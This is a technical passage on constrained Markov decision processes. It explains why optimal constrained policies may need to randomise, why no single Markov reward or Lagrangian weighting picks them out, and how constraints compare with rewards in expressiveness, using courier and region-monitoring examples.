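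Written out, the whole constrained problem is a linear program:

- maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to the flow equation for every state s,
- Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d,
- and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state-action pair.

The limit d is multiplied by (1 − γ) because ρ measures shares of time, while d applies to a discounted total. Without the third line, this is the linear program for an ordinary MDP. Standard software can find the best ρ, and the division above turns it into a policy. The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, and *Linear Programming Methods* warns that the approach becomes impractical when there are very many states and actions.

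### How much randomising is needed

The counting argument also limits how much an optimal policy has to randomise. With n cost limits, the linear program has n more rows, so a corner can have up to n more positive shares than there are states. Each state the agent visits needs one action, which leaves at most n extra actions. The policy randomises only in states that have an extra action, so some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most n states, a result that Szepesvári credits to Altman's book. With 1,000 states and two limits, the agent can take a fixed action in each of at least 998 states.

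The bound also holds beyond finite discounted problems. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves it for long-run averages. It also shows that, with a single constraint, a policy that follows a fixed rota can be optimal without randomness. For instance, a courier judged on its long-run average could take the short route on every fourth trip. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) extends the bound to discounted problems with countably infinitely many states.

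Feinberg and Shwartz also describe an optimal policy that randomises only up to some step and then takes a fixed action in each state. Under a stationary policy that randomises in just one state, the agent may still choose randomly every time it returns to that state, perhaps infinitely often in a run. The policy that stops randomising uses at most n extra actions over its whole course, but the agent has to keep track of the time.

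Randomising once, before the run begins, is also enough. Denardo and colleagues show that with n limits, some optimal policy is a random draw from at most n + 1 deterministic policies. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. The courier's designer could keep two tables, one for each route, and load the first on a quarter of runs.

The bound can be lower still if some limits duplicate others. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) finds that r + 1 deterministic policies are enough for a long-run average sensor-scheduling problem, where r is the number of independent binding constraints. If one constraint limits a time in minutes, a second that sets the same limit in hours does not increase r.

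Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, show that a mixture of k + 1 deterministic policies is enough to match any policy's k expected totals, in problems that end after a finite expected time and may have a continuum of states. For one reward and one cost, that means three policies. Denardo and colleagues need only two because they match only an optimal policy. When policies are plotted by expected cost and expected reward, they fill a convex region whose corners are deterministic policies. Reaching a point inside the region may require mixing three corners, but an optimal policy is always on the boundary, where two are enough.

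### The two-state example with a limit

Szepesvári uses the two-state world to show that an optimal policy may need to randomise. This time γ = 0, so only the first step counts, and a run starts on the left with probability 0.75. As before, p is the probability of staying when on the left. The agent maximises one reward and must keep the expected value of a second reward at 0 or above.

| Starting state and action | Main reward | Constraint reward |
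|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left, move right | 1 | −1 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 1 |

Moving right earns 1 on the main reward and loses 1 on the constraint, and this is the only conflict between the two. Starting on the right earns 1 on both and involves no decision. Averaged over the two starts, the expected main reward is 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p, and the expected constraint score is −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5.

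| Policy on the left | p | Main reward | Constraint score | At least 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move right | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | No |
| Stay half the time | 1/2 | 0.625 | −0.125 | No |
| Stay two times in three | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes, exactly |
| Always stay | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

Without the constraint, the best policy is to always move right, which earns 1, but this policy scores −0.5 on a constraint that requires at least 0. The only other deterministic policy, always staying, is feasible but earns just 0.25. The main reward falls as p rises, so the best feasible policy uses the smallest p that satisfies the constraint, which is 2/3. It earns 0.5, twice as much as the best feasible deterministic policy.

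The linear program gives the same answer. If x is the share of time spent moving right, the starting distribution fixes the share for staying on the right at 0.25 and leaves 0.75 − x for staying on the left. The polytope is therefore the segment from x = 0 to x = 0.75, and the constraint 0.25 − x ≥ 0 cuts it a third of the way along, at x = 0.25. The main reward, x + 0.25, increases with x, so the optimum is at this cut. The shares for staying on the left, moving right and staying on the right are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the probability of staying when on the left is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The policy uses three actions across two states, one more than a deterministic policy would, which is the most the bound allows with one constraint.

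### Why the best policy depends on the start

Let β be the probability that a run starts on the left. If β is at most 0.5, the agent should always move right, because enough runs start on the right to make up for the losses from moving right. If β is above 0.5, the best probability of staying is p = (2β − 1)/β.

| Chance of starting on the left | Best p | Best reward | Best deterministic reward |
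|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No value of p is best in every row of the table, so no stationary policy is best for every starting distribution. Allowing only deterministic policies can also greatly reduce the reward. When the chance of starting on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the best policy barely changes and its reward falls by 0.02, but the best deterministic policy has to switch from always moving right to always staying, and loses more than half its reward.

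Even a policy that is best from each state separately may not be best when the starting state is random. If every run starts on the left, always staying is the only feasible policy. If every run starts on the right, there is nothing to decide, so always staying is as good as anything else. Yet when three-quarters of runs start on the left, always staying earns only half of what the agent could get. (One of Szepesvári's notes names always moving right as the policy that is best from each single state, but from the left it breaks the constraint.)

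In other problems, the starting state can matter more. Zadorojniy (2004), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications*, points out that a policy that is optimal from one starting state may be infeasible from another, and that some starting states may have no feasible policy.

Ordinary MDPs don't have this problem. The starting distribution appears in the flow equations, so changing it shifts the whole polytope. In an ordinary MDP, the best corner moves with the polytope but still belongs to the same deterministic policy. In a constrained MDP, the cost limit stays fixed when the polytope moves, so it cuts the edge at a different point, which changes the probability used to randomise.

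For the same reason, an agent that reconsiders its plan partway through a run can abandon the optimal one. With β = 0.75 and p = 2/3, runs that start on the left average −1/3 on the constraint, runs that start on the right average 1, and the average over all runs is exactly 0. An agent that is on the left and applies the requirement afresh would conclude that it must always stay. Doing so on every such run would reduce the average reward from 0.5 to 0.25. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports a similar failure for limits on long-run expected frequencies. There, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. This failure does not occur when the constraints apply to individual runs.

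Luo and Pappas study long-run averages in a common class of problems, where every stationary policy ends up circulating through a single group of states, wherever it began. The starting state does not matter in these problems because the early steps have no effect on the average. Every starting state therefore gives the same polytope, and the limit cuts it in the same place.

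## Why no single reward picks out the constrained optimum

The courier's best policy within its limit takes the short route on a quarter of its trips. No reward makes this policy the single best one. Any reward under which it scores highest gives the same score to policies that break the limit or earn less. The designer therefore can't drop the limit and rely on a method for ordinary MDPs to find this policy.

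### The argument

The argument covers every Markov reward on the same states and actions. Call the reward w(s, a). It may be the original reward minus a penalty, or it may have nothing to do with the original reward and cost. There are three premises:

- The value of a policy under w is a linear function of its occupancy measure.
- A linear function on the occupancy polytope always has a maximum at a corner, and every corner is a deterministic policy.
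- In some CMDPs, no deterministic policy is optimal.

Suppose the constrained optimum of such a CMDP is optimal under a single reward w. Then some deterministic policy is also optimal under w, and that policy either exceeds the cost limit or earns less of the original reward than the constrained optimum does. The two policies have equal return under w, so training an agent on w does not favor the constrained optimum over the deterministic policy.

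Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove the first premise for long-run averages too.

The courier CMDP has no deterministic optimum when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. Any rewards the designer assigns to the steps of each route add up to some expected total, say x for the short route and y for the long one. A robot that takes the short route with probability p then has an expected total reward of y + (x − y)p. The best choice is p = 1 if x is larger and p = 0 if y is larger, and every p is equally good if they are equal. No choice of x and y therefore makes p = 0.25 better than all the alternatives.

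A reasonable test of whether a reward picks out the constrained optimum is whether every policy that is optimal for the reward also solves the constrained problem. Requiring only that some solution be optimal for the reward is too weak, because a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal. A constrained problem can also have several solutions, so the reward need not single out one of them. No reward passes the test when all the solutions randomise.

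Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. If "optimal" means optimal from every state, then each state has a list of one or more best actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses from these lists. If an optimal policy randomises between two actions in a state, both must be on that state's list, so every other way of mixing them is optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. A Markov reward also can't express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is going left in some states and right in others.

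Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show only that no weighted sum of the rewards in a constrained problem produces the desired policy, which leaves open whether another reward might. Zahavy and colleagues rule out every reward that depends only on the state and action. Their result is about convex MDPs, which include CMDPs and in which the agent minimises a convex function of the occupancy measure. Their proof also relies on the fact that every reward has a deterministic optimum, whereas some convex goals have none, such as spreading time as evenly as possible over all state-action pairs.

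### The Lagrangian and strong duality

There is a well-known theorem that seems to contradict all this. It concerns the Lagrangian, which moves the cost out of the constraint and into the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ ( C(π) − d )

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost, and it can't be negative. With several limits, each has its own multiplier. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian L(π, λ) is the value of policy π under the ordinary reward r − λc, plus a constant, λd, so maximising it means solving an ordinary MDP. D(λ) denotes the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies.

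D(λ) is never lower than the best constrained reward. A feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d, so the term −λ(C(π) − d) is zero or positive and can only raise its score. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

min over λ ≥ 0 of D(λ) = the best constrained reward

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* for bounded rewards and costs, provided that at least one policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The usual guarantee of strong duality does not cover this case because it requires a concave objective, and the expected return is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

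Their proof instead uses P(x), the best reward when the limit is x. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits half and half gives a policy with the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. P at the midpoint is therefore at least the average of P at the two ends, so P is concave. For the courier, P(x) = 6 + 4x up to x = 1, and then stays at 10.

Because P is concave, some straight line touches it at d and never falls below it. Let λ* be the slope of this line. A policy with cost C(π) can earn at most P(C(π)), so for every policy:

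R(π) ≤ P(d) + λ* ( C(π) − d )

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P(d). So D(λ*) is no higher than the best constrained reward, and since it can't be lower either, the two are equal. The best multiplier is the extra reward the agent could earn per unit of extra allowance, which is 4 for the courier.

Slater's condition ensures that the line isn't vertical. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds its slope. If some policy stays within the limit by a margin ξ, λ* is at most the difference between the best constrained reward and that policy's reward, divided by ξ. For the courier, always taking the long route leaves a margin of 0.25 and earns 1 less than the constrained optimum, so λ* is at most 1/0.25 = 4.

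### Why the best multiplier is not enough

Finding λ* and then training on the single reward r − λ*c does not guarantee a policy that solves the constrained problem. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the assumption that it does the scalarisation fallacy. Strong duality implies that the constrained problem and the best weighted problem have the same *value*, but not that they have the same optimal *policies*.

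For the courier with a limit of 0.25, the short route is worth 10 − λ under the weighted reward and the long route is worth 6.

| λ | Short route | Long route | Best policy for r − λc | Expected cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Always short | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | Always short | 1 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Any mixture | Anything from 0 to 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Always long | 0 | 7.25 |
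| 8 | 2 | 6 | Always long | 0 | 8 |

The lowest value in the last column is 7, which equals the best constrained reward, as strong duality implies. But this minimum occurs at λ = 4, the courier's break-even penalty, where the two routes tie, so a robot trained with this penalty may learn any mixture of them.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every constrained optimum is among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at λ*. A constrained optimum earns the best constrained reward and is within the limit, so its Lagrangian is at least that reward, and by strong duality no policy has a higher one. But not every maximiser is a constrained optimum. When λ* is positive, the maximisers that solve the constrained problem are the ones whose expected cost is exactly d. Picking them out therefore requires the limit that the weighted reward was meant to replace.

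The weighted reward contains no information about the limit. The courier's best multiplier is 4 whether the limit is 0.1, 0.25 or 0.9, even though the best policy differs in each case. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) observe the same thing in *Safe Value Functions*, using a discounted example where a system can stay in a safe state or take an action that leads to failure. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. The best penalty is 10, but at that penalty every probability from 0 to 1 has the same value. The same is true for any other positive limit that binds.

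Szepesvári explains the fallacy by analogy with rock, paper, scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but an opponent who is free to respond can exploit every strategy except the even mixture. In the constrained problem, the multiplier plays the role of the opponent. Raising λ above 4 lowers the courier's score if it always takes the short route, and lowering λ does so if it always takes the long one. The Lagrangian equals 7 for every λ only at p = 0.25, so changing λ can't lower the score there.

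The 2019 paper by Paternain and colleagues overstated its result by calling the constrained and weighted problems "equivalent", because its theorem shows only that their values are equal. The same four researchers corrected this in 2021, in the paper that introduced the monitoring problem described below. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) still makes the same inference. It describes the common method of training on r − λc while adjusting λ, and says that the zero duality gap guarantees convergence to the optimal policy. The zero gap alone doesn't guarantee this, because λ can keep moving back and forth across 4, where the courier's two routes tie, so the robot keeps switching between them.

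### The monitoring problem

The courier has only one decision to make, so one might suspect that the trouble comes from its simplicity. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a slightly richer example, in which an agent has to keep watch over two regions. There are three states:

- From region 0, the agent must move to region 1 or region 2.
- From region 1, it can stay or return to region 0.
- From region 2, it can stay or return to region 0.

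In the long run, the agent must spend at least a third of its time in region 1 and at least a third in region 2. It should spend as much of the remaining time as possible in region 0. It can spend at most a third of its time there, so the best outcome is an even split. The agent can achieve this by choosing between the two available actions with equal probability in every region.

Suppose the agent starts in region 0. A deterministic policy always leaves region 0 in the same direction, so it never visits one of the two regions the agent has to watch, and therefore breaks a limit. In the courier example, by contrast, one of the two deterministic policies was at least feasible.

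The weighted reward is 1 for each step in region 0, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2, minus a constant. The following table gives the best policies for each choice of weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't discuss the two partial ties in the fourth and fifth rows, but the weights in those rows don't pick out the constrained optimum either.

| Weights | Best policies | Result |
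|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to region 0 at every chance | Half the time is in region 0, so regions 1 and 2 share half instead of the required two thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in region 1 | No time in region 2 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in region 2 | No time in region 1 |
| One equal to 1, the other below 1 | Divide time in any way between region 0 and the region with weight 1 | No time in the other region |
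| Equal and above 1 | Settle in region 1, region 2 or a mixture | Some mixtures meet both limits, but with no time in region 0 |
| Both equal to 1 | Every policy | Anything the agent can do |

Only the last row includes the constrained optimum. At weights (1, 1), each step is worth the same wherever the agent is, so the reward doesn't favor any policy over another. Strong duality still holds. The Lagrangian subtracts 1/3 for each of the two limits, so every policy scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which equals the largest share of time the agent can spend in region 0 under the constraints.

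Rewards that are not weighted sums have the same problem. A designer could reward particular moves, such as going from region 0 to region 2, and freely choose a value for each of the six state-action pairs. Some deterministic policy would still be optimal, and that policy would neglect a region.

### Where a single reward is enough

The argument needs a CMDP whose optimal policies all randomise. If the constraint isn't binding, the original reward already leads to a solution. (If several policies tie for the highest reward and only some are feasible, a very small penalty on cost breaks the tie in favour of the feasible ones.)

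The argument also fails when a constraint is binding but some deterministic policy is still optimal. Skalse and Abate's result then gives a suitable reward, which is 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. So a reward exists, but it doesn't help to find the policy, because the designer has to solve the constrained problem before writing the reward.

Suppose the courier gains a third route, with a reward of 7.5 and an expected cost of 0.25. Always taking this route is now the best policy for a cost limit of 0.25, and an ordinary penalty will produce that policy. At λ = 5, the short route is worth 5 after the penalty, the long route 6 and the new route 6.25.

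If the new route's reward is only 7, it earns as much as the old mixture of the other two. Always taking it is still optimal for the constrained problem, but no penalty on cost makes it the only optimal route. At λ = 4 all three routes are worth 6, and at any other λ one of the old routes is best. A reward of 0 for the new route and −1 for the others does make it the only optimal route. Markov rewards can therefore single out some policies that weighted sums of reward and cost cannot, but they still can't single out a policy that has to randomise.

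In a finite MDP with a single binding constraint, a deterministic policy can be optimal for only finitely many values of the limit d. Every constrained optimum has an expected cost of exactly d, because if its cost were lower, the agent could mix in a little of a policy with higher expected reward and still stay within the limit. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so their expected costs take only finitely many values. At every other limit that binds and that some policy can meet, no single reward picks out the constrained optimum.

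One of these exceptional values, a limit of 0 on costs that are never negative, is very common in practice. A feasible policy must then avoid all cost with probability 1, so the limit simply forbids certain actions. As Massiani and colleagues point out, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP restricted to the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. This MDP has a deterministic optimum that does not depend on the starting distribution.

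In this case any large enough penalty works. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest expected cost among those that incur any. Suppose this cost is 0.01 and no policy earns over 50 more than the best safe policy. Any penalty greater than 50/0.01 = 5,000 then makes every unsafe policy worse than the best safe one. The same reasoning applies to any limit set at the lowest achievable cost.

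Massiani and colleagues prove a similar theorem for deterministic systems, including those with continuous states, as long as there is an upper bound on the delay between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring. The required penalty can grow exponentially with that delay, because discounting shrinks later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.6, a penalty five steps away shrinks to about 8% of its size.

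The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the rest of the reward. In their simulated satellite task, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the target state, any positive penalty was enough. A reward of 1 for being near the target position, at any speed, required a penalty of 111. The satellite could also receive this reward in some states from which it could no longer avoid failure.

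If every policy has some chance of failing, no policy can meet a limit of 0. For such systems, Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit on risk, which makes randomising necessary again.

However, *ReLOAD* (2023) notes that when a threshold is near the highest or lowest achievable value, one reward dominates and an ordinary MDP gives nearly the right answer. With a limit of 0.01, for instance, the courier earns 6 by always taking the long route, compared with the optimal 6.04.

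### Entropy bonuses and other curved objectives

Ordinary rewards never strictly favour randomising, so a bonus for randomness looks like a natural remedy. Many reinforcement learning methods add one that is proportional to the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. Entropy measures randomness, and is 0 when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely.

It can indeed single out a randomised policy. For the courier, the objective becomes

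(10 − λ) p + 6 (1 − p) + τ H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and τ sets the size of the bonus. The best p satisfies ln( p/(1 − p) ) = (4 − λ)/τ. With τ = 1 and λ ≈ 5.1, the only optimal policy is p = 0.25, exactly as the designer wanted. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) notes that the optimal policy is unique in any MDP with such a bonus.

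This doesn't contradict the argument, because the bonus isn't a Markov reward. The bonus for taking an action, −τ ln π(a | s), depends on how likely the policy was to take it, whereas a Markov reward is the same whatever the policy. With τ = 1, the short route brings a bonus of 1.39 if the robot takes it a quarter of the time and 0.69 if it takes it half the time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes entropy as a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure. The objective is therefore curved and can peak partway along an edge of the polytope, which a linear objective can't do.

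The bonus also doesn't encode the limit. The designer has to calculate λ ≈ 5.1 from the rewards and costs of the two routes, and that value is no longer right when they change. If the short route's reward rises to 12, the robot takes it on 71% of trips with the same λ and τ, almost three times the permitted rate.

Ding and colleagues avoid this by keeping the limit in the problem and letting the multiplier λ adjust. They add τ times the entropy, plus τλ²/2, to the Lagrangian and show that the result has exactly one saddle point, a policy and a multiplier that are each the best response to the other. This policy solves a slightly altered problem and approaches a constrained optimum as τ shrinks. With τ = 0.01, the courier takes the short route on about 29% of trips, a little over the limit. Ding and colleagues suggest training with a slightly tighter limit to compensate.

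Another way to curve the objective is to penalise only the part of the expected cost that exceeds the limit. For the courier, this means maximising

6 + 4p − k · max(0, p − 0.25)

If k is more than 4, the objective rises until p = 0.25 and falls after it, so the constrained optimum is the only maximum. With k = 10, this remains true when the short route's reward rises to 12. This result depends on the penalty having a sharp corner at the limit. If the penalty is instead k times the square of the excess, the best p is 0.25 + 2/k (for k above about 2.7), which is 0.27 when k = 100 and approaches 0.25 only as k goes to infinity. *CSPO* (2026) gives the general rule that smooth penalties typically become exact only as their size goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a corner are exact at a finite size, under further conditions.

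Like the entropy bonus, this penalty can't be written as a number for each state and action. Whether a trip through the corridor incurs a penalty depends on how often the robot takes the short route on average, and the current state and action don't contain that information.

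## What "more expressive" means

The courier's best policy within its limit is beyond the reach of any single reward, which suggests that CMDPs are more expressive than ordinary MDPs. Whether that is true depends on what it takes for a reward to express a task. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences. The numbers are the syntax, and a reward of 7 has no meaning until one knows which policies it makes preferable to which. Researchers have used three accounts of what a task is:

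- a single policy, which the reward must make optimal;
- a set of acceptable policies, which the reward must separate from the rest;
- an ordering of all policies from worse to better, which the reward must reproduce.

CMDPs can express more than single rewards under each account, but the gap appears in different places.

### Making one policy optimal

Skalse and Abate call the question "rather trivial" if a task is a single policy, because for any stationary deterministic policy there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. Under that definition, a constrained problem can express something a single reward cannot only when all of its solutions are randomised policies, as in the courier example with a limit of 0.25.

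With enough limits, a CMDP can single out any stationary policy, including randomised ones, while a Markov reward can single out only deterministic ones. The designer defines one cost for each state-action pair and sets each limit so that the agent can spend no more time on that pair than the chosen policy does. The shares of time under any policy add up to 1, and so do these limits, so a policy that meets all of them must match every share exactly. For the courier, the limits are 0.25 on the short route and 0.75 on the long one, and only p = 0.25 meets both. This method doesn't help find a good policy, because the designer has to know the policy in advance.

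Neither a single reward nor constraints on expected costs can control what a policy would do in states that the agent never visits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state example in which one action in the starting state keeps the agent from ever reaching the other state. Policies that take this action have the same return and the same expected costs, whatever they would do in the other state.

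### Separating acceptable policies from the rest

Abel and colleagues also study tasks that consist of a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible return and all the others earn less.

A courier that travels back and forth between two depots illustrates one of their counterexamples. It can take a north road or a south road in each direction, and the dispatcher wants it to go out by one road and back by the other. The state records only which depot the courier is at. Two of the four deterministic policies are acceptable: out by the north road and back by the south road, or the reverse.

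No Markov reward makes only the two acceptable policies optimal. The return is the sum of one part for the outward trips and one for the trips back. Together, the two acceptable policies use each road once in each direction, as do the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs have the same total return. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones must be optimal too.

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker test, in which the acceptable policies may earn different returns as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. The dispatcher's task fails this test too, because the two pairs have equal totals. Other tasks pass only the weaker test. If the dispatcher forbids only taking the south road both ways, a lower reward for the south road gives that policy the lowest return, but any reward that makes the other three policies' returns equal makes all four equal.

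*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that limits can solve the dispatcher's problem. Each trip by the south road counts as 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the expected discounted total must be at least 2 and at most 8.

| Road out | Road back | Discounted trips by the south road | Between 2 and 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | No |
| North | South | 4.74 | Yes |
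| South | North | 5.26 | Yes |
| South | South | 10 | No |

Miura also shows that some set of limits separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of those of acceptable policies. The condition is necessary because a mixture of policies that meet a limit on expected cost also meets it. The occupancy measures of deterministic policies are corners of the occupancy polytope, so they are never mixtures of other occupancy measures. If all the policies are deterministic, suitable limits therefore always exist, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. The designer needs at most one limit for each unacceptable policy.

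The condition also shows where CMDPs fail. Suppose the courier tosses a coin before every trip to choose the road. Its occupancy measure is halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, so any limits that allow both of them also allow coin-tossing. But the coin-tossing courier goes out and back by the same road half the time, so the limits express the dispatcher's task only if the courier never randomises. Bowling and colleagues note that a simple way of constructing states can resolve a counterexample of this kind. Here, if the state also records the road the courier took out, a reward of 1 for returning by the other road is enough.

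The comparison with single rewards is also a little uneven, because Miura counts a policy as acceptable if it meets the limits, ignoring the reward that a CMDP maximises, while Abel and colleagues require acceptable policies to be optimal. Part of the CMDP's advantage comes from having a pass mark. For the original courier, a single reward equal to minus the cost, with a pass mark of −0.25, separates the policies within the limit from the others, though no reward makes exactly the policies within the limit optimal. Miura proves that one reward with a pass mark is enough if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. The shuttling courier needs two limits because an even mixture of the acceptable pair of policies has the same occupancy measure as an even mixture of the unacceptable pair.

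To see how often single rewards fail, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. They used a linear program to find a suitable reward for each set or determine that none existed. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside specially built examples. But random sets of policies are not much like tasks people would want done, so the experiment can't show how often single rewards fail for real tasks.

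The theorem shows that *some* environments have tasks that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho's informal restatement overstates this by extending it to every finite environment. The original courier is a counterexample because it has one decision and two deterministic policies, and a reward can make either or both optimal.

### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate mainly use a more demanding test, in which the reward must rank every pair of policies as the designer would. They study problems with several rewards, where some rule turns each policy's expected returns into a ranking. Their rule for constrained goals, ConSat, uses two rewards and a threshold c:

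- A policy whose first return reaches c ranks above any policy whose first return does not.
- Among policies that reach c, a higher second return is better.
- Among policies that fall short of c, a higher first return is better.

For the courier, the first return is minus the expected cost and c is −0.25. The best policy is p = 0.25, and policies within the limit rank lower as p falls to 0. Policies over the limit rank below all of these, and get worse as p rises to 1. No Markov reward gives this ranking, because none makes p = 0.25 the only best policy.

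Skalse and Abate's general theorem is that if any single reward reproduces such a ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The ranking depends only on a policy's expected returns under the original rewards, so policies that match on those returns must tie, and the single reward must give them equal returns. Each return is linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear function that never changes while several other linear functions stay fixed must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. The theorem is about reproducing the ranking, so a designer who only wants to make one policy optimal can sometimes succeed with a reward that is not a weighted sum.

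John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about social choice in 1955. It concerns a group in which each member has a utility function over a finite set of outcomes, and the group as a whole has one too. Harsanyi showed that if the group expects the same utility from two lotteries whenever every member does, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, the rewards replace the members' utilities, the possible runs replace the outcomes, and the single reward replaces the group's utility. Harsanyi's proof does not apply directly, because there can be infinitely many runs and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

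Skalse and Abate conclude that no single reward reproduces ConSat except in three degenerate cases:

- Every policy reaches the threshold, so only the second reward matters.
- No policy reaches the threshold, so only the first reward matters.
- The two rewards rank all policies identically, so either one will do.

As stated, the second case also covers a threshold equal to the best achievable first return, even though some policies reach that threshold. A limit of 0 on a cost that is never negative is such a threshold. Suppose a courier has two routes with no cost, worth 6 and 5, and a third worth 10 with a cost of 1. Under a limit of 0, ConSat ranks any use of the third route below always taking the route worth 5. But a single reward that ranks the route worth 6 above the route worth 5 must also rank a policy that nearly always takes the route worth 6, and very rarely the third, above always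 taking the route worth 5. A large enough penalty on the cost still makes the best policy optimal, but no single reward reproduces the whole ranking.

The same happens when a limit binds but the best policy is deterministic. For the courier with a third route (reward 7.5, cost 0.25), a penalty of 5 per unit of cost correctly makes always taking that route the best policy. But taking the new route on 90% of trips and the short route on 10% scores 6.125 after the penalty, even though its expected cost of 0.325 is over the limit. Always taking the long route is within the limit and scores only 6.

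The same problem arises for any ranking that orders feasible policies by reward and puts all the others below them, if the constraint is binding and some policy stays strictly within it. It therefore does not depend on how ConSat ranks the policies that break the limits, which a CMDP leaves unranked. Small changes to the policy strictly within the limit keep it there, so a single reward would have to rank all the policies near it as the original reward does. Two linear functions that rank policies the same way in such a neighbourhood rank them the same way everywhere, so the single reward would also favour the policies that earn more by breaking the limit.

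| Constrained problem | Can a single reward have only solutions as its optimal policies? | Can a single reward reproduce ConSat? |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy meets the limit | Yes | Yes |
| Some policies exceed the limit, but the constraint is not binding | Yes | Rarely |
| The constraint is binding and some deterministic policy is optimal | Yes | Rarely |
| The constraint is binding and every optimal policy randomises | No | No |

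### Constrained goals among other formalisms

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms for specifying a goal. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether, in every finite environment, the first formalism can express every ordering of stationary policies that the second can. CMDPs are not among the 17, but the definitions determine which of the 17 contain ConSat.

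| Formalisms | What a policy's score or rank depends on | Contain ConSat? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards, average rewards, reward machines, linear temporal logic, and three kinds of general function of a run | The expected score of a run | No |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected return plus a function of the action probabilities in each state | No |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | Any function of one expected return | No |
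| Outer multi-objective reinforcement learning, functions of occupancy measures, functions of the distribution over runs | Any function of several expected returns, or something equivalent | Yes |
| Functions of policies, and four kinds of direct ordering | Anything from several expected returns to the whole policy | Yes |

The seven formalisms in the first row cannot express the original courier's goal because they all score each run and then average the scores, and for the courier this average is a straight line in p. This is true even of the formalisms that are much more flexible than Markov rewards, such as reward machines, which keep a limited memory of past events, and temporal logic, which can require one event to follow another.

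Regularised reinforcement learning, which includes entropy bonuses, can express the original courier's goal but not that of the courier that shuttles between depots. Suppose each trip by the south road earns 1 and costs 1, and the limit on the discounted cost is 8. ConSat then ranks the two policies that use different roads out and back above the two that use the same road both ways. The regularised score is still the sum of an outward part and a return part, so the two pairs must again have equal totals, and it cannot rank both policies in one pair above both in the other.

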